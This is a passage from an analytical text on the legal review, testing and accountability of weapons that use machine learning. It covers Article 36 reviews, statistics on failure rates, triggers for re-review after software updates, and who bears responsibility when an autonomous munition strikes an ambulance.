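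None of this would bind a court. If the munition killed a busload of refugees, the specification would be evidence of how carefully the army had prepared, but judges could still find that the commander should not have launched it that day.

The objection is strongest for states that buy their weapons abroad. Officials in the exporting country may have accepted the one-in-1,000 figure with their own enemies and countryside in mind, and the buyer may receive a munition with that judgement already in its software. Boutin sees procurement as the buyer's chance to test and certify the weapon. A small state without a test range would have to ask the seller for the list of judgements and the reasons for them, and be prepared to refuse the weapon if the seller withheld them.

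## How can a weapon that uses machine learning be tested and reviewed?

A munition can meet its specification and still be unlawful to use, because the people who wrote the specification may have misjudged the law or the battlefield. Weapons reviews, in which a state assesses whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, are meant to catch such mistakes and usually draw on test results. States developed these reviews for weapons like shells and missiles, which behave much the same after approval as before it. But software that has learned to recognise targets from examples may behave differently after an update or in another place.

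### Who has to review a weapon, and for what

Under Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I*, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a state that buys a weapon cannot rely on the seller's review. The duty also extends beyond weapons, and Buchan would include software such as Lavender because it helps an army choose whom to attack.

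Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, and they can approve the weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. A reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of those limits. Boulanin and colleagues report that such "yellow-lighted" reviews have become more common.

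The Protocol has more than 170 parties. The United States and Israel have not joined it but review new weapons as a matter of policy. The United States denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) find another basis for the duty to review weapons in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which virtually every state has accepted. Article 1 obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war, and they argue that a state that fields a weapon without checking its legality has not taken reasonable steps to do so. Buchan accepts this argument but thinks the resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it would require a review only before fielding and only against the law of war.

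Few states seem to comply. An article in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, reported in 2019 that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, and Buchan still relied on that figure in 2026. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) describes a 2015 forum at which fourteen states compared their procedures. Other states may review weapons without announcing it, and the true number is hard to establish because governments usually classify the results. They have good reason to, since a thorough review lists a weapon's weaknesses, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out how often, if ever, reviewers reject a weapon.

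While negotiating the Protocol, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea did not win wide support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The resulting duty specifies who must act and what they must do, but other states have no way under it to show a breach. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that governments could at least disclose how they conduct reviews, at what stages and against which standards. That would reveal which states have no procedure, though a state with an excellent procedure on paper could still approve every weapon it reviews.

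### What machine learning changes

A reviewer can test an artillery shell by having a few hundred fired and measuring where they land, and shells from the same factory will land in much the same pattern next year. The accuracy of an image-recognition system, however, depends on how closely new images resemble the ones it learned from, and it can fall even when the difference is not obvious to a person. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original.

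Conditions in a war differ greatly from those on a test range. Developers may have few pictures of enemy vehicles in combat and fill the gaps with synthetic ones. Buchan writes that if nobody can explain why a network distinguishes civilians from combatants so well in tests, its success may be "more luck than judgement".

An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Someone who tampers with the training data can make a recogniser misclassify certain targets, and Goussac and Liivoja warn that tests under normal conditions would not reveal this. Buchan gives the example of altering a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport. An army might cause its enemy's weapons to make such an error to blame the enemy for the deaths.

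Reviewers often depend on the manufacturer for test data. Some states told Boulanin and colleagues that the manufacturer's documents may be enough for a review. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends independent evidence, which is safer to rely on but costs more than some governments can afford.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers show a series of civilian vehicles to the munition that searches the road beside a town, and count how often it would have attacked one. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials without a failure to bring this chance down to 5 per cent or less, because a munition with a failure rate of *p* would then very likely have failed at least once. For small values of *p*, this takes about 3/*p*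 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | About 300 | About 475 |
| 0.1 per cent | About 3,000 | About 4,750 |
| 0.01 per cent | About 30,000 | About 47,500 |

An army that set a limit of one attack on a civilian transmitter per 1,000 flights of its radar munition would need 3,000 test flights without such an attack.

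A minimal test would also reject many good weapons. A munition with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit in the first row, would get through 300 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. The manufacturer would be tempted to restart the test after each failure. But a munition that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, and about an even chance of passing at least once in fourteen attempts. A reviewer therefore needs the results of every test, including those the manufacturer abandoned.

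The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use, and neither assumption holds in battle. If testers drive the same ten lorries past the camera thirty times each, they get 300 trials but learn only about those ten lorries. Errors also come in clusters, because every copy of the munition runs the same network. If one copy mistakes a ladder on a van's roof for a gun barrel, the others probably will too, and fog can cause errors in every munition launched that morning.

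The choice of conditions can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose the munition wrongly attacks 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles on dry roads and 20 per cent in snow. It would have about a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 summer trials without a wrongful attack, and the fault would then appear in the first winter operation. To guard against this, testers could repeat the trials in three kinds of weather and four kinds of terrain, by day and by night. Ruling out a 1 per cent failure rate in each of these 24 combinations would take 7,200 trials, at 300 per combination. Even then, an enemy would have good reason to look for conditions that the trials did not cover.

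Simulation makes thousands of trials affordable, and some states argue that it can cover more situations than physical tests. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS recommended "realistic simulations". UNIDIR has published difficult scenarios that could help testers choose what to simulate. However, programmers can include only conditions they have thought of, and a simulated tank may lack the detail that causes the network to make errors with a real one. Physical trials are still necessary to check whether the simulation predicts their results correctly.

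### Why half the alarms can be false

A commander needs to know how common targets are, as well as the recogniser's error rates, to predict what share of strikes will hit the wrong vehicle, even if those rates have been measured perfectly. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the road during the search, and ten of them are enemy armoured vehicles. The recogniser detects 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. On average it flags 9.5 of the ten targets and 9.9 of the 990 other vehicles. So 9.9 of the 19.4 flagged vehicles, or 51 per cent, are civilian vehicles or others that cannot lawfully be attacked, such as military ambulances.

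| Targets among 1,000 vehicles | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1 per cent |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9 per cent |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51 per cent |
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 91 per cent |

The software is the same in every row. It could pass a test with almost no false alarms on a range where half the vehicles are tanks, yet be disastrous beside the town.

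The manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate, since it correctly classifies about 990 of the 1,000 vehicles on the road. Software that never flagged anything would be slightly more accurate, because it would misclassify only the ten targets. A reviewer should therefore ask for the two error rates separately and combine them with an estimate of the traffic.

To reduce the share of wrong flags on this road to 5 per cent, the recogniser would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,000 of the other vehicles. Demonstrating this would require testing it on around 6,000 different vehicles without a single mistake. Checking each vehicle again with the same software would help less than one might expect, because the software would tend to repeat its errors.

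### What error rate does the law allow?

International humanitarian law does not specify an acceptable error rate. A soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake does not break the rules on attacks, so the law tolerates some errors. But a commander who knew that half the vehicles a munition flagged as targets were not targets could hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify what was being attacked.

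Boulanin and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time could pass a review. The kind of failure matters greatly, because a munition that overlooks 5 per cent of tanks is less useful to the army, while one that mistakes 5 per cent of buses for tanks will kill civilians.

One proposal is to require a weapon to do at least as well as a competent person. This comparison helps show whether people living beside the road would be safer, but a weapon could pass and still be too inaccurate to use. Suppose drone pilots watching the same road detected as many targets as the munition and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of other vehicles. About two-thirds of the pilots' flags would be wrong, compared with half of the munition's. The munition would meet the standard, but a sensible commander would stop both.

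The comparison is also hard to make fairly. The army has to decide whether to test an exhausted conscript or an experienced pilot, and how long to let them look. It would need about 2,300 vehicles for the pilots and as many for the munition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1 and 2 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. Averages can also hide a dangerous pattern, for example if the pilots' mistakes were scattered but the munition attacked every ambulance of a certain make. Some participants in the Geneva debate would tolerate fewer errors from machines than from people, while others fear that comparing the two will encourage armies to rely more on machines.

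A fixed threshold would be easier to enforce. States might agree, for instance, that a recogniser may wrongly flag at most 0.1 per cent of non-target vehicles. An independent laboratory could check this with 3,000 suitable trials, and a small state could write the same figure into its contracts. On the road with ten targets, about 9 per cent of flags would then be wrong. But if only one vehicle in 1,000 were a target, the share of wrong flags would return to 51 per cent. A threshold for the software alone therefore cannot guarantee an acceptable result. Governments might also be reluctant to publish a number that could look like a quota of civilians an army may kill.

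Practitioners consulted by Boulanin and colleagues thought reviewers should judge the failure rate case by case. This approach fits the law best, because what is feasible or excessive depends on the facts, and a rate that would be reckless near a town may be acceptable on the open sea. It is also the easiest to abuse, because the state judges its own weapon in secret, with no set figure to meet. Even two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

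A reviewer could combine these approaches by setting a maximum error rate for the software and, as a condition of use, a maximum number of other vehicles per target in the area. If the army wants at most 5 per cent of flags to be wrong, a figure someone would have to justify, this munition's error rates allow no more than five other vehicles for every target. A commander can compare that ratio with recent surveillance, and an inspector can later check whether the commander did so. The condition would rule out the road beside the town, where there are 99 other vehicles for every target. The army would still need to consider whether a drone pilot or another available weapon would do less harm, as the duty of precaution already requires.

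### When does an update need a new review?

Participants in a May 2025 symposium considered an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Engineers would have to update the software, sometimes within hours. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two American military lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the discussion and ask whether the earlier approval would still apply.

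Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes new only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but modifying defensive software so that it attacked enemy networks would. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) proposes a similar test for AI, borrowed from the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. The test would require a new review after "significant changes" but not after "minor changes" that did not affect the weapon's operational effects.

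States differ on when to review a weapon again. The UK government has promised a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. According to a Belgian officer quoted on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Belgium reviews a weapon again if a modification alters its function. US Army rules require a new opinion if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. Australia has said it will review autonomous weapons throughout their service.

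| Approach | What triggers a new review | Would the tyre update count? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Any change in use or capability | Probably |
| Belgium | An altered function | Probably not, since the weapon still attacks tanks |
| US Army | A substantial change in intended use or effects | Unclear |
| Buchan | A material change | Unclear |
| Australia | Review continues throughout service | Yes |

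Most of these tests depend on somebody being able to see how important a change is. With machine learning, that is often impossible before the weapon is tested. Engineers might add only a few hundred photographs of tanks covered in tyres to the training data, but retraining could adjust every weight in the network. The munition might then recognise the tanks again but also start attacking lorries that carry tyres, even though its function and intended use had not changed.

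It would be more sensible to base the decision on behaviour. After every update, engineers would test the new version on the reviewers' original images and on new images of whatever the update might confuse. If the software wrongly flagged more vehicles than the approval allowed, or began to attack a new type of target, the army would have to suspend the update until lawyers had reviewed it. Running thousands of stored images takes minutes, but finding 300 different lorries loaded with tyres takes longer, and the army would need that many to rule out even a 1 per cent error rate. The reviewers would also have to keep their test images away from the developers, because a network can learn to do well on images used to train it.

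A weapon's performance can change even if nobody changes its software. The enemy may adopt a new disguise, or refugees may fill a road that was nearly empty when reviewers estimated its traffic. Boulanin and colleagues list new information about a weapon's performance or effects as a recognised reason for another review. An army can act on such information only if it keeps collecting it. Buchan rejects continuous legal review, but his rule also needs continuous monitoring to work well.

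Goussac and Liivoja find a legal basis for going further in the duty to ensure respect for the law of war, which covers existing weapons as well as new ones and continues after an army fields them. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies takes a middle position in *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (November 2026), which calls for continuous legal review of materially modified systems.

The same problem is more acute for weapons that learn in the field. Several states have told the GGE that software must not override a commander's limits while a weapon is in use. Boulanin and colleagues noted in 2021 that states had paid little attention to the more likely case of an army retraining a recogniser between missions on images it has just collected. The recommendation to review significant modifications, which the GGE cut in September 2026, could have covered such retraining.

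### Reviews at the speed of a war

Even a good trigger for a review is of little use if the review takes months. McKee and Colclough think the US Army's central review office cannot keep pace with the kind of innovation seen in Ukraine. They propose letting lawyers in combat units carry out preliminary reviews, giving regional headquarters authority over modifications to approved systems, and creating a fast-track board that could use AI to rank cases by urgency. Germany already reviews cyber tools as it plans particular operations, and the Lieber Institute post on war algorithms presents this as a useful model for AI.

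Buchan cautions that commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to review an AI weapon on the battlefield, and may be unable to reach anyone who has it. A unit lawyer with an hour to approve the tyre update would probably have to trust the engineer who wrote it.

McKee and Colclough's idea of an overarching review for the basic system could avoid this problem. The central office could approve the munition along with its test images, maximum error rates and permitted types of target. A unit lawyer would then only have to check that each update stayed within those limits and send any that didn't to headquarters. This would work for most routine updates, but less well for the tyre update, because the central office would have no images of lorries carrying tyres until somebody thought to collect them.

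Governments have begun to compare their review methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that officials presented their national practices at a voluntary, Australian-sponsored meeting in Geneva in March 2025, the third in a series. In their 2025 post for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja recommend a functional approach, in which reviewers ask what each part of a system does and whether the law regulates it. This should reduce the time spent arguing about whether a piece of software is a "new weapon" and help reviewers apply the broad definition in the Geneva elements.

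Shared methods would make reviews easier to compare, but reviewers would still not know how many mistakes are too many. As Goussac and Liivoja point out, a review applies existing law and cannot create new standards. A lawyer who wanted to reject the munition because half its flags were wrong would have to rely on general words such as "feasible", and perhaps persuade a general who needed the munition urgently.

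## Who answers when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

Suppose the munition that searches the road beside a town classifies an ambulance as an armoured vehicle and attacks it, killing the driver, a paramedic and two patients. The manufacturer's programmers had trained the software on very few pictures of ambulances. The army's reviewer had approved the munition only for roads with at most five other vehicles for every target. The commander knew that traffic was much heavier than that, and that about half the vehicles the munition flagged would not be targets, but ordered the launch. The operator entered the search area and launched the munition without knowing about the reviewer's condition.

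The attack was almost certainly unlawful, because the commander had not done everything feasible to verify the target. If the road had been nearly empty of civilian traffic, the same strike might have been a reasonable mistake and therefore lawful, though the wreck would look the same. As Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, the law is badly suited to giving the public the immediate clarity it wants after an attack that kills civilians.

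### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes under the Rome Statute of 1998. The crimes closest to an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon are intentionally directing attacks against civilians and intentionally directing attacks against medical vehicles that display a protective emblem such as the red cross.

Article 30 of the Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists (for example, that a vehicle is an ambulance) or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, an honest mistake of fact, even a careless one,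 excludes guilt if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge.

The commander meant to launch the munition but did not intend it to hit an ambulance or know that it would. This was recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. ICC judges at first disagreed about whether that is enough for intent. In 2007 a pre-trial chamber in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, accepted that a person can have intent if he foresees a crime as a possible result and reconciles himself to it. Another chamber rejected this in 2009, and in 2014 the court's appeal judges required the person to be virtually certain of the consequence.

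A 51 per cent chance of hitting the wrong vehicle is far from virtual certainty. But if the commander had launched ten munitions and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would hit proper targets would be 0.49¹⁰, or about 0.08 per cent. The commander would have been practically certain of hitting at least one wrong vehicle, without knowing which. A prosecutor could argue that this satisfies Article 30. The defence would reply that the commander directed every munition at armoured vehicles, and that the Statute has no general crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. No court has decided this question for an autonomous weapon.

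Other courts have accepted recklessness. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, of crimes that included attacks on civilians. It held that "wilfully", the word *Additional Protocol I* uses for such attacks, covers recklessness but not simple negligence. A national court that followed this reasoning might convict the commander where the ICC would not.

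| Person | What they did | War crime under Article 30? | More likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Launched the munition, believing it would attack armoured vehicles | No | None, unless the operator ignored a warning or an order |
| Commander | Knowingly broke the review condition | Probably not for one munition; arguable for ten | Discipline, or a court martial for neglect of duty |
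| Reviewer | Approved the munition with a suitable condition | No | None, unless the reviewer concealed bad test results |
| Programmer | Used too few pictures of ambulances | No | Dismissal, or a claim against the employer |

All four could be guilty if they acted deliberately. A programmer who added ambulances to the target profile in order to kill patients would be as liable as someone who planted a bomb. But a programmer who merely suspected that the army would use the munition carelessly would probably escape conviction, because the ICC can usually convict someone for assisting a crime only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Prosecuting developers is also difficult because, as Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack pointed out in 2014, they usually finish their work before a war begins, and a war crime has to be connected with an armed conflict.

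Requiring a person to approve the strike would not necessarily make a conviction easier. An operator who glanced at the image and accepted the software's label, perhaps because of automation bias, would also have made a mistake of fact.

People can make similar mistakes with conventional weapons. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship was looking for a building held by the Taliban in the Afghan city of Kunduz. It fired instead on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. The US military concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but that nobody had committed a war crime because nobody had known it was a hospital. It disciplined 16 people, with measures such as reprimands and suspensions, and prosecuted none.

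### What a commander should have known

Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a lower standard for military commanders. A commander is responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew, or "should have known", that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them or refer them to the proper authorities. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

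Article 28 applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, so its "should have known" standard does not cover the ambulance case, even though any commander who read the review would have known about the risk. The operator committed no crime, and a munition cannot commit one because it has no intent and is not a person. Some lawyers have suggested treating a sufficiently autonomous weapon as a subordinate, but that would require courts to find a guilty mind in software, and no court has done so.

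Article 28 would apply if the operator had deliberately targeted ambulances with the munition and the commander had failed to notice the signs. It could then make a negligent superior liable for a serious crime, but it adds very little when the machine makes an error that nobody intended.

A commander has less excuse once a first mistaken strike has been investigated. If investigators report that the software mistakes a certain make of ambulance for an armoured vehicle, a commander who launches the same version on the same road a week later cannot plausibly claim ignorance. The ICC might still find the risk too uncertain to amount to intent, but a court martial could more easily convict for neglect. However, an army that never investigates its first mistake can keep claiming ignorance.

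### The state's responsibility

A state is responsible under international law if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out this test in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts widely use them. *Additional Protocol I* adds that a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts" of members of its armed forces and must pay compensation if the case demands it.

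Attribution is simple in the ambulance case because the commander, the reviewer and the operator all acted for the army. Nobody has to decide whether the munition made a choice. The state would be responsible even if the commander had disobeyed orders. If a private contractor had launched the munition on the army's instructions, the launch would normally count as the state's act too.

State responsibility does not generally depend on intent, so a state can be responsible for careless acts that are hard to prosecute as war crimes. But a claimant still has to show that the state broke a rule, and the duty of precaution requires only what is feasible. If the commander had met every condition and the munition had still hit the ambulance, the state could argue that it had broken no rule and owed nothing.

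Even if the families have a strong case, they might have no court to bring it to. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and both states must have accepted its jurisdiction. A court in the country where the ambulance was hit would normally have to grant the attacking state immunity. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2012, after Italian courts had awarded compensation for Nazi Germany's crimes. The families might in theory be able to sue in the attacking state's own courts, but American law, for example, bars claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime.

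A determined government can sometimes obtain compensation for victims' families. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States before the International Court of Justice in 1989. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians on board, without accepting legal liability. That was $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The families waited almost eight years and needed a government willing to take up their case. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the United States paid about $6,000 for each death, as a gesture of sympathy.

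### The manufacturer

The families might do better to sue the company that made the munition, because they would not have to prove that anybody wanted to kill. Under American product liability law, they could argue that the recogniser was defectively designed because its makers could reasonably have trained it on more ambulances. They could also argue that the company should have warned the army about the error.

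Military suppliers have a special defence, which the US Supreme Court established in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot drowned. His father claimed that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect under state law if three conditions are met:

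- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

This defence has a sensible reason behind it. The government may knowingly accept a danger in exchange for a better weapon, and a jury should not overrule that choice by making the supplier pay. Without it, suppliers would also add the cost of lawsuits to their prices.

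But the conditions fit a trained network less well than a hatch. An official who approves a drawing of a hatch can see which way it opens. The company chose the munition's training pictures, and the army may have approved only a maximum error rate. The families could argue that the defence protects government decisions, and that the government never made one about ambulances. The company would answer that it had met the error rate, but it could do that even if the munition attacked every ambulance of one make.

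The duty to warn has a similar weakness. It covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a company that never tested its software on ambulances would have had nothing to report. The Supreme Court added this condition to keep suppliers from hiding what they knew, but it gives them no reason to find out more.

The families of some passengers on the Iranian airliner met a second obstacle when they sued the government and several companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. It reasoned that Congress had not wanted negligence law to apply to people American forces fire at in combat, and that allowing the claim against the companies would defeat that purpose. On this reasoning, it would not matter whether Aegis was badly designed. The ambulance families would face the same argument, even if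 they could show that the munition had failed to meet its specification.

Courts elsewhere may treat suppliers differently. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. No court has tested whether it applies to a munition fired in a foreign war, and the families would first have to find out who made the software. A contract may let the army recover its losses from the company, but an army that has paid the families nothing has little reason to sue its supplier.

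### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers debated this question before diplomats did. Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004, in a paper about learning machines in general. He held that people can fairly be responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning can change its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of what they do.

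In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could make bad choices, and they could not foresee this one. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong, because fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths.

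He compared these weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but understand too little to bear full responsibility. The comparison works best for a weapon that makes something like decisions. It fits less well for the munition that hit the ambulance, which does not keep learning. Testers had measured its errors, so the commander knew roughly how often it would hit a wrong vehicle, though not which one. A person who fires into a crowd does not choose a particular victim either, and nobody thinks this removes the blame.

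This supports the most common reply to Sparrow, that somebody always chose to deploy the weapon. The choice can be blameworthy even if its exact result was unforeseeable. In the ambulance case, the reply is convincing because the commander knew about the condition and broke it. The reply is weaker if everyone behaved reasonably and the software failed in a way no test had revealed. The commander's choice still caused the deaths, but it is hard to say what the commander should have done differently.

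Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that conventional weapons also sometimes kill unlawfully without anyone deserving serious punishment, as when a bomb's guidance fin jams or a crew misreads a map. A human crew carried out the Kunduz hospital attack, and it led to no criminal trials. So the gap between carelessness and a war crime existed before autonomous weapons did.

However, it may widen that distance. Investigators at Kunduz could question the crew that had looked at the hospital and those who had sent it there, and they identified errors by 16 of them, but nobody looked at the ambulance before the munition struck it. The causes lie in a set of training pictures, an average error rate, a traffic estimate and a launch order, and each may involve only slight carelessness. An army could spread the decisions so widely that no person's share justifies more than a reprimand.

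Another reply is that an institution can assign blame in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could freely agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of using it. This would settle who has to resign, and it might make that person much more cautious. Consent also partly answers Sparrow's objection that it is unfair to punish people for what they could not control.

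But an officer whose career depends on signing does not consent very freely. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A rule that held the operator responsible in the ambulance case would make the operator a moral crumple zone. It would be fairer to hold the commander responsible, provided the commander had the test results and the power to refuse the launch.

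### Repairs for commanders

Investigators often struggle to find out who decided what, and naming a responsible commander for every launch would solve that problem. The named officer would confirm that the traffic, area and duration fell within the review conditions. If that confirmation were false, a court martial could convict the officer of breaking a specific order, without having to decide whether half the flags being wrong was "excessive" or what was "feasible". This would work well against the commander in our example, but it could not be used against an officer who had met every condition.

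Proving a false confirmation requires records of the settings and of what the officer saw, so the rule depends on the army keeping logs. The penalty must also be serious enough to deter commanders who are under pressure to destroy tanks. A commander who expects a reprimand for hitting an ambulance and a medal for stopping an armoured attack may decide to take the risk.

Some lawyers would add an offence of reckless deployment, which could apply to anyone who launches an autonomous weapon while aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will attack protected people or objects. That would cover the commander of a single munition, without an argument over whether the unlawful attack was virtually certain. Article 14 of the CCW's amended mines protocol is a partial model. It requires states to punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol.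 A protocol on autonomous weapons could use the same clause with "recklessly" added.

States could also amend the Rome Statute, as they did in 2017 to make using blinding laser weapons a war crime. But such an amendment does not cover crimes committed by nationals of a member state that has not accepted it, or on that state's territory. Several of the countries that matter most, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, have not joined the Statute.

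The main difficulty with the offence is the word "unjustifiable". Every attack near civilians carries some risk, and commanders will fear that prosecutors will judge them with hindsight. They may turn to artillery, which can be less accurate but which the offence would not cover. Applying the offence to all weapons would remove that incentive, though far fewer states would probably accept it. Recklessness also requires awareness of the risk, so an officer could escape liability by not reading the test results. Legislators would have to add a duty to read them.

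### War torts and compensation

Rebecca Crootof would put less weight on finding a guilty person and more on making states liable. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she proposes that states be liable for serious violations of international humanitarian law, which she calls "war torts". She argues that autonomous weapons may do things that look like war crimes, such as downing a passenger jet, without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, which leaves nobody to convict. She compares this with the Industrial Revolution, when factories and railways injured many people by accident and tort law grew to make the owners pay.

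Strict liability means the state pays without proof that it was careless. The law often uses it for dangerous activities whose benefits go to one party and whose risks fall on others. The nearest international example is the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, which makes the launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars under the convention and on other grounds, and the Soviet Union paid half in 1981.

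If a war tort requires a violation of the law, the ambulance families still have to show that the attack was unlawful, which they may be unable to do without the army's records. Crootof went further in 2022 and proposed that states should pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. The families would then have to prove only that the state's weapon had hit the ambulance, which is much easier but may still be hard where both sides use similar drones.

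The broader version, which covers harm by all weapons, also removes an incentive to choose the deadlier option. Suppose drone pilots would have hit two ambulances over the same period in which the munition hit one. An army that had to pay only for harm by autonomous weapons could save money by using the pilots, even though they would kill more people. But covering all weapons would make the proposal far more expensive, and governments that will not accept a binding ban on some autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept open-ended liability for every war.

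Critics also worry that liability would put a price on civilian deaths. At $6,000 a death, the four deaths in the ambulance would cost the army $24,000, which might be less than the price of the munition. At the airliner settlement's rates, the total would be between $600,000 and $1.2 million. Even that may not deter a rich country fighting for its survival, but the money would still help the families, who at present may get nothing.

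A compensation fund could pay victims' families sooner. States that use autonomous weapons might contribute according to how many they field, and the fund would pay any family that could show how a relative had died. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, a UN commission paid $52.4 billion in compensation, which shows that an international body can process claims at that scale. But the money came from Iraqi oil revenue, under the authority of the Security Council, after Iraq had lost the war. A voluntary fund would have no such income. It would also do little to make armies careful unless a state's contribution rose with each accident, as insurance premiums do.

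### Investigation and the Geneva clauses

All these repairs require someone to find out what happened. An obligation to investigate would also prevent an army from remaining ignorant of a fault it could correct. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS included such an obligation, worded as "must", but left investigations to each state's internal mechanisms.

Russia wanted to delete this clause. Its delegate called the clause an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and compared the word "must" to a dictate, according to a United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026. Pakistan replied that the clause prescribed no forum, institution or procedure, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. In den Bosch had already clarified that the mechanisms concerned only a state's own use of these weapons. The next morning, according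 to another United Nations transcript, he cut the clause to what he called the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

Pakistan's defence also shows how little the clause required. An army could comply by having the commander's superior investigate the ambulance strike and then keeping the report secret. After the Kunduz attack, Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under *Additional Protocol I*. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and did not get it. A stronger clause would set a deadline, require investigators from outside the chain of command and make the state give the families at least a summary of the report.

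The accountability clauses in the December draft gave some support to the idea of a responsible commander. They required states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating these weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control", but did not require a named person for each launch. The drafters also said that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", which excludes the defence that the munition decided by itself but does not settle who is responsible. A state could cite the draft's duty to suppress violations as a reason to create an offence of reckless deployment. The draft provided no basis for strict liability or a compensation fund beyond the general law of state responsibility.

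Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in Geneva in March, welcomed the clause on machines and argued that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over weapons. This is largely right about blame, since it is unfair to punish someone for an outcome they could not influence. It is less convincing about compensation, because a state can pay for the damage done by a falling satellite that nobody controls, and it could do the same for a munition.

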